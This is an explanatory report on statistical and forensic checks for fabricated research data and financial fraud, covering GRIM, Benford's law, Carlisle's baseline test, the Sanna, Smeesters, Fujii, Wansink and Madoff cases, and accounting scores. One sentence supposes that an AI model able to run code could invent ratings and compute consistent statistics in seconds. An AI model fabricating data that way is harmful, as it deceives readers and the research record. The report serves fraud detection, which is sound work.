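GRIM and GRIMMER barely distinguished the retracted papers from the comparison papers. Minor p-value errors were less common in the retracted papers, so an auditor who flagged every paper with one would have had a balanced accuracy of about 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. Crone suggests that fabricators may take extra care over their numbers to avoid suspicion, and that an absence of errors could be a subtle warning sign. It would be a poor one, because a third of the comparison papers had no minor errors either. The difference between the groups could also be due to chance, since there were only 34 retracted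 papers.

One of the figures, 55.8%, itself fails this check, though probably for an innocent reason. No whole number of papers out of 34 rounds to 55.8%. Nineteen papers would be 55.88%, which rounds to 55.9%, so Crone most likely cut off the last digit instead of rounding.

Crone also tried a test for too many p-values just below .05. It flagged none of the retracted papers and about 3% of the comparison papers.

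Only effect sizes distinguished the retracted papers from the comparison papers. Crone measured them with Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. After accounting for which comparison papers were matched to which retracted paper, the retracted papers' effects were larger by 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.46. Individual retracted papers were harder to identify. Crone had enough data to compare 36 retracted papers with their own comparison papers, and 19 of the 36 had significantly larger effects. Crone did not test the honest papers one at a time in the same way, so the false positive rate is unknown. Unlike an arithmetic check, this comparison also requires the auditor to know what effects other researchers usually find, because a large effect is arithmetically possible.

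The GRIM results are less reliable because the papers rarely gave group sizes. Crone usually had to estimate them by dividing the total number of people by the number of groups and rounding down, so 50 people in four groups became 12 per group. Crone thinks wrong estimates may have hidden some impossible means, which could explain why only 11 of the 103 papers failed GRIM, compared with half of those that Brown and Heathers tested. But a wrong group size should more often make a correct mean look impossible, especially in small groups, so wrong estimates seem unlikely to explain pass rates of 98%. Large groups may also explain the low failure rate, since nearly any mean passes when a group has close to 100 people.

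The 70 retracted papers also probably come from far fewer than 70 fabricators. Most date from 2005 to 2015 and come from social psychology and neighbouring fields. The Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel, who published in those fields, invented data for 55 co-authored studies and has many retracted papers. If he was careful with arithmetic, that could affect the results a great deal. The sample also includes only detected fraud. Fabricators who were never caught may behave differently, and some of their papers could be among the 366.

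Even so, there is reason to expect this result. Researchers who make up averages directly will often choose impossible ones, but if they instead invent 20 individual ratings and calculate the mean, standard deviation and p-value in a spreadsheet, the numbers will be consistent with each other, even if they have never heard of GRIM. The invented ratings may still differ from real ones, for example in how often each first digit occurs (Benford's law) or in how similar the standard deviations are, but arithmetic checks cannot detect that. An AI model that can run code could invent the ratings and do the calculations in seconds.

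These checks therefore mainly measure carelessness, which is found in both honest and dishonest researchers. The retracted papers show that results can be consistent without being trustworthy. Motulsky's *Book Review*, about a 2025 handbook of such methods by Heathers, wrongly treats the two as linked when it describes the methods' purpose as showing whether results are "internally consistent and therefore trustworthy".

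### Using a failure to demand the data

An impossible mean can still be a reason to ask for the original data. This is roughly what happened to Brian Wansink, a well-known food researcher who ran Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab. Van der Zee, Anaya and Brown (2017), in *Statistical heartburn*, examined four of the lab's papers about diners at an Italian restaurant buffet. They tested whether the means, standard deviations and test statistics were possible with the stated number of diners, recalculated the p-values and compared the papers' claims with each other. They could not get the data, but they reported over 150 inconsistencies. Anaya (2017) repeats this count in *Statistical infarction*, a follow-up with colleagues.

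Cornell's first review concluded in April 2017 that the errors were not scientific misconduct (Gelman, 2017). The medical journal JAMA later asked the university to examine Wansink's work. Cornell replied that Wansink had not kept the original data and that it could not vouch for the studies, and JAMA retracted six of them in September 2018, according to KQED. The criticism had spread from the buffet papers to these six, which the original arithmetic checks did not cover, and JAMA retracted them because the data were missing.

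A Cornell faculty committee found that Wansink had misreported data, used problematic statistical techniques and failed to preserve research results. The university removed Wansink from teaching and research. Wansink admitted to mistakes but told the Associated Press (2018) that none of the misreporting was intentional. One example, from a statement in Retraction Watch's *Wansink admits mistakes, but says there was "no fraud, no intentional misreporting"* (2018), is that two papers gave the wrong ages for preschool children.

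Brown and others then wrote an open letter asking Cornell to release its full findings. The provost's reply went further than the university had before, saying that the committee had found "by a preponderance of the evidence" that Wansink falsified data and calling the conduct "reckless", according to WSKG's *Cornell Finds Laboratory Head Falsified Data* (2018). WXXI News' *Cornell finds laboratory head falsified data* (2018) reports that Cornell also began a second investigation, into whether the misconduct extended to federally funded research. The finding of recklessness doesn't establish whether Wansink lied, since a reckless researcher can publish false numbers and believe them.

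## Checking whether data look as honest data usually do

Invented data that pass every arithmetic check may still look different from honest data. To spot the difference, an auditor needs to know what honest data usually look like, and several well-known tests fail because their users get this wrong.

### Benford's law

In many collections of numbers, more begin with 1 than with any other digit. Benford's law puts the share that begin with the digit d at log10(1 + 1/d), which is 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. *Detecting Corruption* (Ensminger and Leder-Luis, 2025) gives an intuitive reason. A sum of money has to double for its first digit to go from 1 to 2, but has to grow by only about 12% to go from 8 to 9.

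Suppose a company submits 100 invented invoices whose amounts start with each digit about equally often. An auditor can use a chi-square test to compare these first digits with Benford's law. For each digit, the auditor takes the gap between the actual and expected number of invoices, squares it and divides by the expected number.

| First digit | Expected | Invented invoices | Squared gap ÷ expected |
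|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1 | 12 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 17.6 | 11 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 11 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 9.7 | 11 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 7.9 | 11 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 11 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 5.8 | 11 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 5.1 | 11 | 6.8 |
| 9 | 4.6 | 11 | 8.9 |

The last column adds up to a score of about 38. If honest invoices follow Benford's law, only 1% of honest lists will score above 20.1, so the auditor has good reason to look further. With 50 invoices in the same proportions, the score would be about 19 and the list would pass.

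Many honest numbers don't follow Benford's law. Nearly all adults are between 100 and 199 centimetres tall, so nearly all their heights begin with 1. *Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science* (Hartgerink, 2020) lists several conditions for the law to apply. The numbers should be true quantities measured from zero, range from about 1 to 1,000,000, and have no cut-off at either end. People should not have rounded them or chosen them for how they look, as shops do with prices.

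Trade and accounting data often come close to meeting these conditions. Ted Hill, the mathematician who set the coin-tossing homework, proved that numbers drawn from many different distributions tend to follow the law under certain conditions. If a price and a quantity are independent and either one follows the law, their product does too.

### Honest importers with few products

Customs officers can use Benford's law to look for importers who understate the value of their goods. Cerioli, Barabesi and colleagues (2018), in *Newcomb–Benford law and the detection of frauds in international trade*, examined how often honest importers would fail the test. They could not be sure any real importer was honest, so they simulated 85,500 honest ones for each combination of transactions and products. For each transaction, they picked a unit price and a quantity at random from a year of Italian customs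 declarations for the same product.

They set the chi-square test to flag 1% of honest importers if the law held. The table shows how many it actually flagged.

| Transactions | 1 product | 5 products | 20 products | 40 products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.3% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 7.1% | 4.5% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 200 | 9.4% | 6.9% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| 500 | 13.2% | 12.6% | 6.2% | 3.1% |

The test works as intended for importers with many products, but it flags up to 13 times too many single-product importers. Shipments of a single product vary too little in value for their first digits to follow Benford's law. This difference is real, so a longer record makes the problem worse by making the difference easier to detect.

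Cerioli and colleagues then turned some of the simulated importers into fraudsters by replacing some of their declarations with fakes. They first used importers with as many products as transactions, for whom the law holds. When half of an importer's 200 declarations were fakes with evenly spread digits, the test caught about 80% of the fraudsters. It caught 20% when half of 50 declarations were fake, and fewer than 10% when a fifth of 200 were. It caught many more when all of a fraudster's fakes began with the same two digits, which can happen when an importer keeps declaring amounts just below a duty threshold.

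To protect honest importers with few products, Cerioli and colleagues instead compared each real importer with 10,000 simulated honest ones that had the same number of transactions and products. They flagged the real importer only if its digits were further from Benford's law than those of 99% of the simulated ones. This brought the false positive rate back to 1%. But for importers with one product, the test now missed almost every fraudster who used evenly spread digits, because digit patterns vary so much between products that these fakes no longer stood out.

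The correction worked much better when the simulated importers also traded in the same products as the real one. If 5% of importers with 500 transactions in one product faked half their declarations, 72% of the original test's flags would fall on honest importers. The improved correction reduces this to 19% and still catches 89% of the fraudsters.

Cerioli and colleagues also tried this version on 15 real traders from an unnamed EU country. It flagged five known fraudsters and none of the traders whom customs officers had audited and cleared.

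### Results that are too similar

Fabricators may also underestimate how much results vary by chance, as Hill's students did when they left out long runs of heads. In *Just post it*, Simonsohn (2012) used this tendency to identify two psychologists whose published results were suspiciously similar.

In one experiment by Lawrence Sanna and colleagues, participants went up to a theatre stage, went down to the orchestra pit or stayed at ground level, and then poured hot sauce for a stranger to eat. The three groups of 15 poured averages of about 40, 86 and 66 grams, yet their standard deviations were nearly identical, at 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65. In groups this small, chance alone should make the standard deviations vary by about 4.6, even if the true spread is the same in every group.

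Simonsohn simulated the experiment 100,000 times, and the standard deviations were this close together in only 1.3% of the simulations. That alone is weak evidence, since anyone who reads enough papers will come across a coincidence this unlikely. But the standard deviations in the paper's other two experiments were also unusually similar, and only 15 of 100,000 simulated papers had standard deviations this close together across all three.

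Simonsohn had noticed how similar the standard deviations were before calculating how unlikely that was, which makes the calculation less convincing, so he looked at other papers. Researchers who had run similar experiments reported standard deviations that varied much more. In an earlier paper by Sanna and colleagues, the probability of standard deviations as similar as those reported was below 1 in 58 billion. The raw data for the hot sauce paper then ruled out typing errors and showed that the gap between the highest and lowest values was nearly the same in every group.

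The second psychologist, Dirk Smeesters, reported averages that were too similar. Smeesters and a colleague had divided 169 people into 12 groups for a quiz and predicted that six groups would do well and six badly. Within each set of six, the averages were so close that only 21 of 100,000 simulations produced averages as close. Smeesters told investigators that two questions might have been coded wrongly. Simonsohn points out that coding errors would have added random variation and made the averages less similar.

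Both men resigned after the analyses led to investigations. Akst reports in *Another Victim of Suspicious Data* that the investigation into Smeesters found evidence of misconduct in two papers. Simonsohn could analyze the data without knowing whether standing on a stage makes people kinder, but he needed to know how much results vary in experiments of this kind, which he learned from other people's papers.

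### Patients before treatment

Clinical trials allow a similar test, because researchers assign patients to groups at random. Before treatment starts, the groups should differ in age, weight and blood pressure only by chance. John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, developed a method that calculates a p-value for each of these differences and combines the p-values into one number per trial. If the patients are real and the assignment was random, this number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Groups that match too well or differ too much are suspicious.

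Hartgerink compares ten simulated honest trials with ten invented ones, all with 100 people per group, to show what crude fakes look like. In one honest trial the group averages were 48.4 and 49.2, while in one invented trial they were 49.913 and 49.918. The p-values ranged from 0.25 to 0.88 across the ten honest trials and were all above 0.99 in the invented ones.

The method's best-known success is the case of Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist. Three researchers questioned Fujii's data in 2000, but a reviewer accused them of being on a "crusade" and nobody investigated. In 2012 Carlisle analysed 168 of Fujii's papers and found that the groups in them were far too similar. An investigation followed, and journals retracted 183 papers by Hartgerink's count. *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* (Klang and Olsson, 2026) gives the number as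 172. Carlisle's method later gave similar results for a second researcher's trials.

Klang and Olsson applied the method to 568 trials that nobody had singled out as suspicious. The trials came from all fields of medicine and were added to PubMed, a database of medical papers, over 18 days in February 2022. By chance, 10% should have had a combined value in the top or bottom twentieth of the range, but 26.2% did. In most of these, the groups were too different rather than too similar.

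Some of these flags have innocent explanations. Researchers sometimes confuse the standard deviation with the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size. This mistake makes groups look much more similar or much more different than they were. Klang and Olsson found that it could account for 32 of the 149 flagged trials.

Carlisle's method also treats every measurement as separate evidence, but measurements can be related. Heavier patients, for example, tend to have higher blood pressure, so if one group happens to be heavier, it will probably differ in other ways too. When Klang and Olsson assumed a correlation of 0.4 between all measurements in a trial, the share of flagged trials fell to 17.1%. At a correlation of 0.8, it was 9.2%, about what chance would produce. Few trials are likely to have correlations that high throughout, so correlation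 probably explains only part of the excess.

The rest could come from faulty randomisation, other errors or fraud. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, which examines trials of spine treatments, argues that only an investigation can establish which. It also criticises an earlier study for telling readers that, because the test had found nothing, they could generally assume such trials were genuine.

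False data are much easier to detect in records of individual patients than in averages. The journal *Anaesthesia* decided in 2016 to screen all submitted trials with Carlisle's method. Among more than 500 submissions, Carlisle found false data in 14% and judged 8% to be fatally flawed "zombie trials", according to *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*. When he could examine individual patient data, he found false data in 44% of trials and judged 26% to be entirely fabricated, according to *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)*. Since the 14% includes these trials, the rate among the others must have been lower.

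If editors asked for patient data mainly when they already had doubts, some of this gap reflects their choice of trials. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes a nine-month pilot, begun in 2023, in which the journal asked for patient data from every trial it sent for peer review. The percentages also depend on Carlisle's judgement, because there was usually no ground truth to check it against.

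### Paying researchers to fabricate data

Crone could study only fabricators who had been caught. In *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019), Hartgerink and three colleagues avoided this problem by paying researchers to fabricate data. They told participants in advance that they would test the data statistically for signs of fabrication, and offered a bonus to the three who were hardest to detect.

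In the first experiment, 39 psychology researchers invented averages and standard deviations for four studies of anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. In the second, 28 researchers invented data on individual participants in a Stroop test. In this test, people name the colour a word is printed in and usually take longer if the word is the name of a different colour.

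The genuine data came from the Many Labs projects, in which dozens of laboratories ran the same experiments and published everything. Hartgerink and colleagues had 36 genuine data sets for anchoring and 21 for the Stroop test. The table gives the AUROC for each kind of test (0.5 is no better than guessing).

| What the test looked at | Anchoring (averages and standard deviations) | Stroop (individual data) |
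|---|---|---|
| First digits, against Benford's law | – | 0.02–0.55 |
| Last digits, against an even spread | – | 0.38–0.51 |
| Too many high p-values | 0.50–0.52 | – |
| Correlations between measurements | – | 0.55–0.83 |
| Similarity of standard deviations | 0.76–0.83 | 1.00 |
| Size of the effect | 0.73–0.76 | 0.98 |

The digit tests did no better than guessing. When Hartgerink and colleagues applied Benford's law to average reaction times, the AUROC was near zero, which means that genuine data looked more suspicious than fabricated data. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of honest data, the test flagged all 28 fabricated sets and all 21 genuine ones. Reaction times cover too narrow a range for Benford's law to apply, since nobody responds in under 50 milliseconds and few people take more than two seconds.

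The test for too many high p-values works much like Carlisle's, and it also did no better than guessing. But the participants' spreadsheet showed them the p-values as they typed, so they could see when a result looked too perfect. A fabricator who ignores p-values could still produce too many high ones, so this finding doesn't show that Carlisle was wrong about Fujii.

Comparing standard deviations worked well only when the measurements were similar. The version that Hartgerink and colleagues had originally planned treated guesses about miles and guesses about births as if they should vary equally. It had an AUROC of 0.26, and a variant of it flagged all 75 sets. The figures in the table come from a version that compared only similar measurements, which caught nine of the 39 fabricated sets at a threshold of 1% and flagged none of the genuine ones. Hartgerink and colleagues devised this version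 after seeing the first results, so it still needs testing on new data.

For the Stroop data, the same kind of test separated fabricated sets from genuine ones perfectly, because the fabricated standard deviations were too similar to one another compared with the genuine ones. But the genuine standard deviations didn't fit the theory either, so all 49 sets would have failed by the usual standards of statistical significance. Without the Many Labs data for comparison, an auditor would also have accused the researchers whose data were genuine.

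Fabricators also exaggerated the effects they were supposed to find, as in the retracted papers that Crone examined. On a scale where 1 is the maximum, the median effect in the anchoring studies was 0.89 for fabricated data and 0.66 for genuine data. Only three of the 28 fabricated Stroop effects were within the range of the genuine ones. Comparing effect sizes is simple, but it would probably work less well with published papers as the standard, because journals prefer striking results and honest published effects therefore tend to be too large as well.

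It is unclear how much a random number generator helps a fabricator. In the anchoring experiment, the effect-size test had an average AUROC of 0.60 for the 11 participants who used one and 0.80 for the 28 who did not. In the Stroop experiment, where 19 of the 28 participants used one, using a generator made almost no difference. Participants chose whether to use a generator, and the groups were small. A fabricator who uses a generator also still has to know how large a realistic effect is.

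More than half of the datasets in each experiment were fabricated. Hartgerink calculates that at a more realistic base rate of 2%, only 29% of flagged studies would actually be fabricated, even if a test caught every fabricated study and flagged just 5% of honest ones. Hartgerink therefore advises against using statistics alone to look for fabrication.

### Aid spending and election returns

Digit tests did better on a World Bank aid project in Kenya, which spent $224 million in dry regions on things like schools, wells and training courses. After a complaint, World Bank auditors spent two years checking 28,000 transactions against receipts, bank statements and vehicle logs, and interviewing suppliers. They classed 66% of the transactions as suspected fraudulent or questionable.

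Ensminger and Leder-Luis ran ten tests on the spending and attendance figures that 11 districts had reported. The auditors had examined five of these districts.

| District | Tests failed, out of 10 | Transactions the auditors found suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Wajir | 7 | 75% |
| Isiolo | 6 | 74% |
| Samburu | 6 | 68% |
| Garissa | 6 | 62% |
| Tana River | 3 | 44% |

The correlation is 0.93, but with only five districts the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to nearly 1, and the result depends heavily on Tana River. Ensminger and Leder-Luis published their tests long after the auditors had reported. Because the auditors found extensive problems in every district they examined, the comparison cannot show how often an honest district would fail the tests.

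The standard first-digit test would have missed the fraud if Ensminger and Leder-Luis had applied it only to the project as a whole. The combined spending figures fit Benford's law well enough to pass, but seven of the 11 districts failed when tested separately. In Ijara, for example, 2 was the first digit almost twice as often as expected. Officials in different districts probably favoured different digits, so their deviations cancelled out in the combined figures.

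Other tests relied on knowledge of the region and the project. In digits after the first, officials used 2 and 8 too often and 1 and 9 too rarely. People show the same preferences when they estimate their ages in African censuses. In one report, Ensminger and Leder-Luis found eight training courses listed in different villages over the same three weeks, although the district had too few vehicles and trainers to run them all at once. Three of the courses cost exactly the same amount.

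One test provides some evidence of intent. Officials used too many high digits in the ten-thousands place, where each extra unit was worth about $150, and somewhat too few high digits in the places worth least. A careless bookkeeper would make errors in both directions, so errors that consistently bring in more money are harder to explain as carelessness. The test doesn't show which official knew about them.

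First-digit tests are much less suitable for election returns, because officials draw precincts to be of roughly similar size. After the 2020 US presidential election, people on social media shared charts showing that Joe Biden's vote totals in the precincts of cities such as Chicago departed from Benford's law, and presented this as evidence of fraud. But suppose that each precinct has between 500 and 900 voters and that a candidate wins 60% to 80% of them. The candidate's totals will run from 300 to 720, so none can begin with 1, 2, 8 or 9, although Benford's law predicts that 57% of them should.

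A losing candidate in the same city might get between 5% and 30% of the vote, or 25 to 270 votes. These totals cover a wider range and can begin with any digit, so they may look more natural. The test would then make the more popular candidate look like the cheat, even if every vote is genuine. Comparing the totals with those from earlier elections in the same precincts would be more sensible, though they can also differ because voters changed their minds.

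### Finding honest data to compare with

The successful tests compared the data being checked with genuine data of the same kind, or at least with data from similar places. Cerioli and colleagues needed declarations for the same products, and Hartgerink and colleagues needed results from the same experiments. Ensminger and Leder-Luis compared districts with similar economies, climates and populations, so there was little innocent reason for their figures to differ.

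Choosing such a comparison takes some knowledge of the subject, though less than judging the data directly. A customs officer has to know that an importer sells shoes and find honest records of other shoe imports, but doesn't have to know what the shipment is worth. Sometimes the auditor needs to know more. Data Colada, a blog that Simonsohn co-writes, found a paper in which people who reported more shame tended to report less embarrassment. That is arithmetically possible, but real ratings of these emotions show the opposite.

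Comparable honest data are hardest to find when an advisor can do things nobody else can. If an AI model designs a drug that works far better than any before it, honest trial results will show an unusually large effect, as fabricated results tend to. An auditor who compares the honest results with earlier trials may flag them for the size of the effect alone.

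## Screening companies and investment funds for fraud

For nearly 18 years, Bernard Madoff reported gains that averaged just under 1% a month, with hardly a losing month, and his investors believed no other fund manager could match him. In December 2008 Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, confessed to running a Ponzi scheme, in which the manager invents the profits and pays investors with other investors' money. Few of his clients understood how he was supposed to be making money, but an auditor could have checked several of his claims without understanding his strategy.

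Madoff called his method a split-strike conversion. He claimed to buy 30 to 35 large American stocks that together behaved like the S&P 100, an index of 100 big companies. He also claimed to buy put options, which pay out if the index falls below a set level, and to sell call options, which cost the seller money if the index rises above a set level. Because the puts limit losses and the calls limit gains, a fund that does this should rise and fall with the stock market, but by less.

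### Returns too smooth for the method

Around the start of 2000, a Boston investment firm asked Harry Markopolos, who ran a similar strategy at the firm, to copy Madoff's strategy. Markopolos decided that Madoff's results were probably fraudulent and took his analysis to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. He sent it again in March 2001, in an email now public as the SEC's *Requested Files* (2001).

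Madoff had reported a loss in only 3 of the 87 months since January 1993, while the S&P 500, a broader index, fell in 26 of them. In August 1998 the index lost 14.58% and Madoff reported a gain of 0.30%. The puts he described could not explain this, because they pay out only after the index has fallen some way.

Bernard and Boyle (2009), in *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns*, later worked out what the method should have earned. They used the returns of Fairfield Sentry, a feeder fund that collected money from investors and passed it to Madoff. They then simulated a split-strike conversion over the same 215 months, with options set 5% above and below the index.

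The simulated fund earned 11.68% a year and Fairfield Sentry reported 10.59%, so the average return looked plausible. But Fairfield Sentry's volatility, a measure of how much returns vary, looked implausibly low at 2.45% a year, compared with 10.72% in the simulation. More realistic option prices also cut the simulated return by about 5 percentage points a year, which made even Madoff's average hard to match.

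Bernard and Boyle call the reported returns "theoretically impossible", based on a calculation that assumes the manager holds the whole index. They cite another study in which a manager whose stock picks beat the index by 8.5 percentage points a year could have produced similar results, at least before allowing for realistic option prices. That would take extraordinary skill, but Madoff's investors thought he had it, so smooth returns alone could not show whether he was exceptionally skilled or lying.

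Markopolos also overstated one part of the case. In his testimony to Congress, *Testimony of Harry Markopolos, CFA, CFE* (2009), he put the correlation between Madoff's returns and the stock market at 6% and called this a clear sign of fraud. He said he would not have questioned a correlation between 30% and 60%. But according to Bernard and Boyle, his 2005 submission to the SEC gave the correlation as 0.3, or 30%. The 0.06 was the fund's beta, which measures how far a fund tends to move when the market moves. Bernard and Boyle would still have found 0.3 suspicious, since the correlation in their model is always above 0.73.

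### Too many options for the market

Markopolos's second check did not depend on how skilled Madoff was. According to a marketing document for one of the feeder funds, the calls and the puts each covered an amount equal to the value of the stocks, so a fund with $3 billion in stocks would need $3 billion of each. The Chicago Board Options Exchange published how many of these options existed.

On May 2, 2000, a total of 102,745 calls and 122,731 puts existed on the S&P 100. Each contract covered $100 times the index. With the index at 776.75, that was $77,675 of stocks per contract, so all the calls covered about $8.0 billion and all the puts about $9.5 billion. Markopolos thought Madoff had between $3 billion and $7 billion in the strategy, which would have required 38% to 88% of the calls and 31% to 73% of the puts.

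Markopolos copied the numbers from the *Wall Street Journal*, and the test took him less than half an hour. It relied on figures published by the exchange, which Madoff did not control. But those figures covered all traders together, and in 2000 Madoff's claimed share was still below 100%, so to conclude that the trades were fictitious, an auditor also had to know that other traders would notice anyone who held a third of the market. The case became stronger as the fund grew. By 2008 Markopolos estimated the fund at $30 billion, over three times the amount that all the calls or all the puts had covered in May 2000.

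Madoff could have traded options privately, and those trades would not have appeared in the exchange's figures. A complaint that reached the SEC in 2004 argued that he could not have found enough private trading partners either. In 2005 Madoff told SEC examiners that he had stopped using options after January 2004, but trade confirmations his firm issued to Fairfield Sentry in 2005 still listed options.

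At least one investor reportedly asked Madoff for records of his option trades and compared them with the times and prices in the industry's public data feed. None of the records matched, and the investor withdrew a large sum. Markopolos heard this from a former options manager and repeated it in an email with the subject line *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York* (2009). The story is second-hand, but the method is sound, and an investor can use it without judging whether the strategy could work.

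### The depository's records

The stocks were even easier to check. The Depository Trust Company, which holds securities for American financial firms, keeps a record of how many shares each firm has. After Madoff confessed, the SEC's inspector general hired experts to compare this record with the statements Madoff had sent out. Their results are in the inspector general's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009).

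Madoff's paperwork listed 35,682,300 shares in 14 companies as belonging to Fairfield Sentry on January 26, 2005. The depository had 90,200 shares in those companies under the name of Madoff's firm, about one for every 400 he claimed. Most of those probably belonged to a separate, genuine part of his business, which traded shares with other firms.

The experts also compared trading volumes. The statements of another feeder fund, Kingate, showed trades in 1,643,600 shares of the software company Oracle on March 14, 2005, but Madoff's firm had reported only about 136,850 to Nasdaq that day. Kingate's claimed volume was between 2 and 12 times the reported volume for every stock on every day the experts examined, and Kingate was just one of about 15 such clients.

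An exceptionally skilled manager might have had smooth returns, but would still have needed to own the shares. Madoff's remaining excuse was that he traded in Europe. SEC examiners asked Barclays, the bank he had named, and it replied that his account had no recent transactions. Barclays also mentioned a related company that did business with Madoff, but the examiners never contacted that company.

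Most people who doubted Madoff could not have used this check, because only the SEC, Nasdaq, the clearing companies and the industry's own regulator had access to the trading records. The data were too incomplete for even the SEC's experts to verify the option trades. US Treasury bills would also have been hard to trace, since foreign institutions can hold them. According to Markopolos, one large feeder fund's accounts showed only Treasury bills at year-end, so its accountants had no trading positions to inspect.

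### Why the warnings did not lead to detection

The SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008. It conducted two investigations and three examinations but never verified his trades with an independent party, as Inspector General David Kotz explained in a Senate Banking Committee hearing (*Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure*, 2010).

In December 2003, examiners drafted a letter asking the industry's regulator for Madoff's trading data, but did not send it because they thought the data would take too long to review. Kotz pointed out that there would have been very little to review, since Madoff was not making the trades. Enforcement staff later received an outside report that Madoff had no option positions on a particular date, which conflicted with his claims, but they did nothing further about it.

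Part of the problem was that Markopolos had described two possible frauds to the SEC. Madoff might be inventing his returns, or he might be earning them illegally by front-running, which means trading ahead of his customers' orders to profit from the price changes those orders cause. Examiners in 2004 and 2005 concentrated on front-running. The 2005 team found none and closed the case without learning where the returns came from.

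The examiners also noticed contradictions in what Madoff told them. He first claimed to have no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15". According to Kotz, the examiners either disregarded such problems or asked Madoff to explain them and accepted his answers.

Some SEC examiners also distrusted Markopolos because he was an outsider. In *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting*, an email exchange between examiners, Lamore (2005) describes him as motivated by money and as lacking "the detailed understanding of Madoffs operations that we do". Much of that understanding came from Madoff, whose account the team relied on even though, according to one examiner, he had been vague about how he carried out his trades.

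The 2008 financial crisis ended the scheme because investors needed cash and Madoff could not pay them. Markopolos believes that many turned to Madoff first because his fund seemed the safest and easiest to withdraw from.

### Flags for suspicious hedge funds

No regulator can investigate every fund as thoroughly as the inspector general's experts investigated Madoff's, but a computer can search the monthly returns of thousands of funds for suspicious patterns. *Suspicious Patterns in Hedge Fund Returns and the Risk of Fraud* (Bollen and Pool, 2012) tested how well this works for hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for wealthy and institutional investors.

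One of their flags marks funds that report too few losing months. Another marks returns that repeat too often, such as exactly 1.1% again and again, because people who invent numbers tend to reuse them. A third marks returns unrelated to any standard benchmark, such as the stock or bond market. Vanderbilt University, where Bollen worked, calls these "random returns". Invented returns may lack the link to a market that real investments usually have.

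Bollen and Pool collected 195 "problem" funds that had faced SEC enforcement actions or investor lawsuits. *Five cheats for catching hedge fund cheaters* (2010), a Vanderbilt article, puts the number of other funds at 8,575. Vanderbilt University's *Study Supports SEC Approach to Detecting Hedge Fund Fraud* reports that 51% of the funds charged with reporting violations had random returns, compared with 23% of the non-problem funds.

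If these figures are the flag's sensitivity and false positive rate, its balanced accuracy is 0.64. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 funds report false returns. The flag would mark 102 of them and 2,254 honest funds, so only about 4% of the flagged funds would be dishonest. The real share could be somewhat higher, because some funds that nobody has charged may also be frauds. But a charge or a lawsuit does not prove that a fund lied.

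Honest funds trigger these flags for ordinary reasons. Some managers balance their investments so that the market's movements cancel out. Others own loans or property that are not traded daily, and their estimates of the value of these assets may change slowly. *The Madoff Case* (RiskData, 2009) describes a commercial screen that marked 78 funds as suspicious, only six of which were identified frauds.

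Another pattern provides better evidence of misreporting. *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?* (Bollen and Pool, 2009) combined the monthly returns of many funds and found far more small gains than small losses. The gap disappeared in the three months before an audit. Skill at avoiding small losses should not vary with the timing of audits, so some managers were probably reporting small losses as small gains when they expected nobody to check. The combined figures cannot show which managers did this.

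### The M-score and the F-score

An auditor can compare more figures in a company's accounts than in a fund's returns. An invented sale adds to the company's reported profit but brings in no cash, and the unpaid bill stays on the books. An auditor can look for these side effects without knowing anything about the company's products.

Messod Daniel Beneish, an accounting professor at Indiana University, combined eight such measures into the M-score in the late 1990s. The first seven in this table compare one year with the previous year, so a value of 1 means no change.

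| Measure | Weight |
|---|---|
| Unpaid customer bills as a share of sales | +0.920 |
| Gross profit margin (last year's divided by this year's) | +0.528 |
| Share of assets other than current assets, property and equipment | +0.404 |
| Sales | +0.892 |
| Depreciation rate (last year's divided by this year's) | +0.115 |
| Selling and administrative costs as a share of sales | −0.172 |
| Debt as a share of assets | −0.327 |
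| Profit not matched by cash, as a share of assets | +4.679 |

The auditor multiplies each measure by its weight, adds the results and subtracts 4.84. A company where nothing has changed and all profit has arrived as cash scores −2.48. A higher score is more suspicious, and a common threshold is −1.78. The normal distribution converts the score into an estimated probability of manipulation, which is about 0.7% at −2.48 and 3.8% at −1.78.

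In a worked example from the University of Toronto Mississauga, a company's customers took an average of 108 days to pay in 2015 and 131 days in 2016. The first measure is therefore about 1.20, which raises the score by 0.19 compared with no change. The company's total score is −2.113, which corresponds to a probability of 1.7%, so it passes. The slower payments could be a sign of invented sales, but the company may have given its customers more time to pay.

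Only some of the eight measures test whether the accounts fit together. Others, such as a falling profit margin, pick out companies whose managers may feel pressure to cheat, so an honest company in difficulty can also get a bad score.

Dechow, Ge and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements*, developed a similar measure called the F-score. They studied companies accused of misstatements in 2,190 SEC enforcement releases from 1982 to 2005, according to the abstract quoted in Alpha Architect's 2015 article of the same title. They looked at the companies' accounts, stock market data, and facts such as the number of employees. If a company's assets grow quickly while its workforce shrinks, for example, the assets may not be real. A company with a score of 1 is as likely as the average company to have misstated its accounts, and a company with a score of 2 is twice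 as likely.

In Beneish's original study, the M-score flagged about 76% of manipulators and wrongly flagged 17.5% of other companies. With a threshold of 1, the simplest version of the F-score flagged about 69% of misstated annual reports and 36% of other reports. Models often do worse on new companies than on those their developers studied.

### What the errors cost

Misstatements are so rare that these false positive rates are a serious problem. In the data of Dechow and colleagues, only about 37 in 10,000 annual reports were known to be misstated. The F-score would flag about 25 of those 37 and over 3,600 other reports, which is more than 140 wrong flags for each right one.

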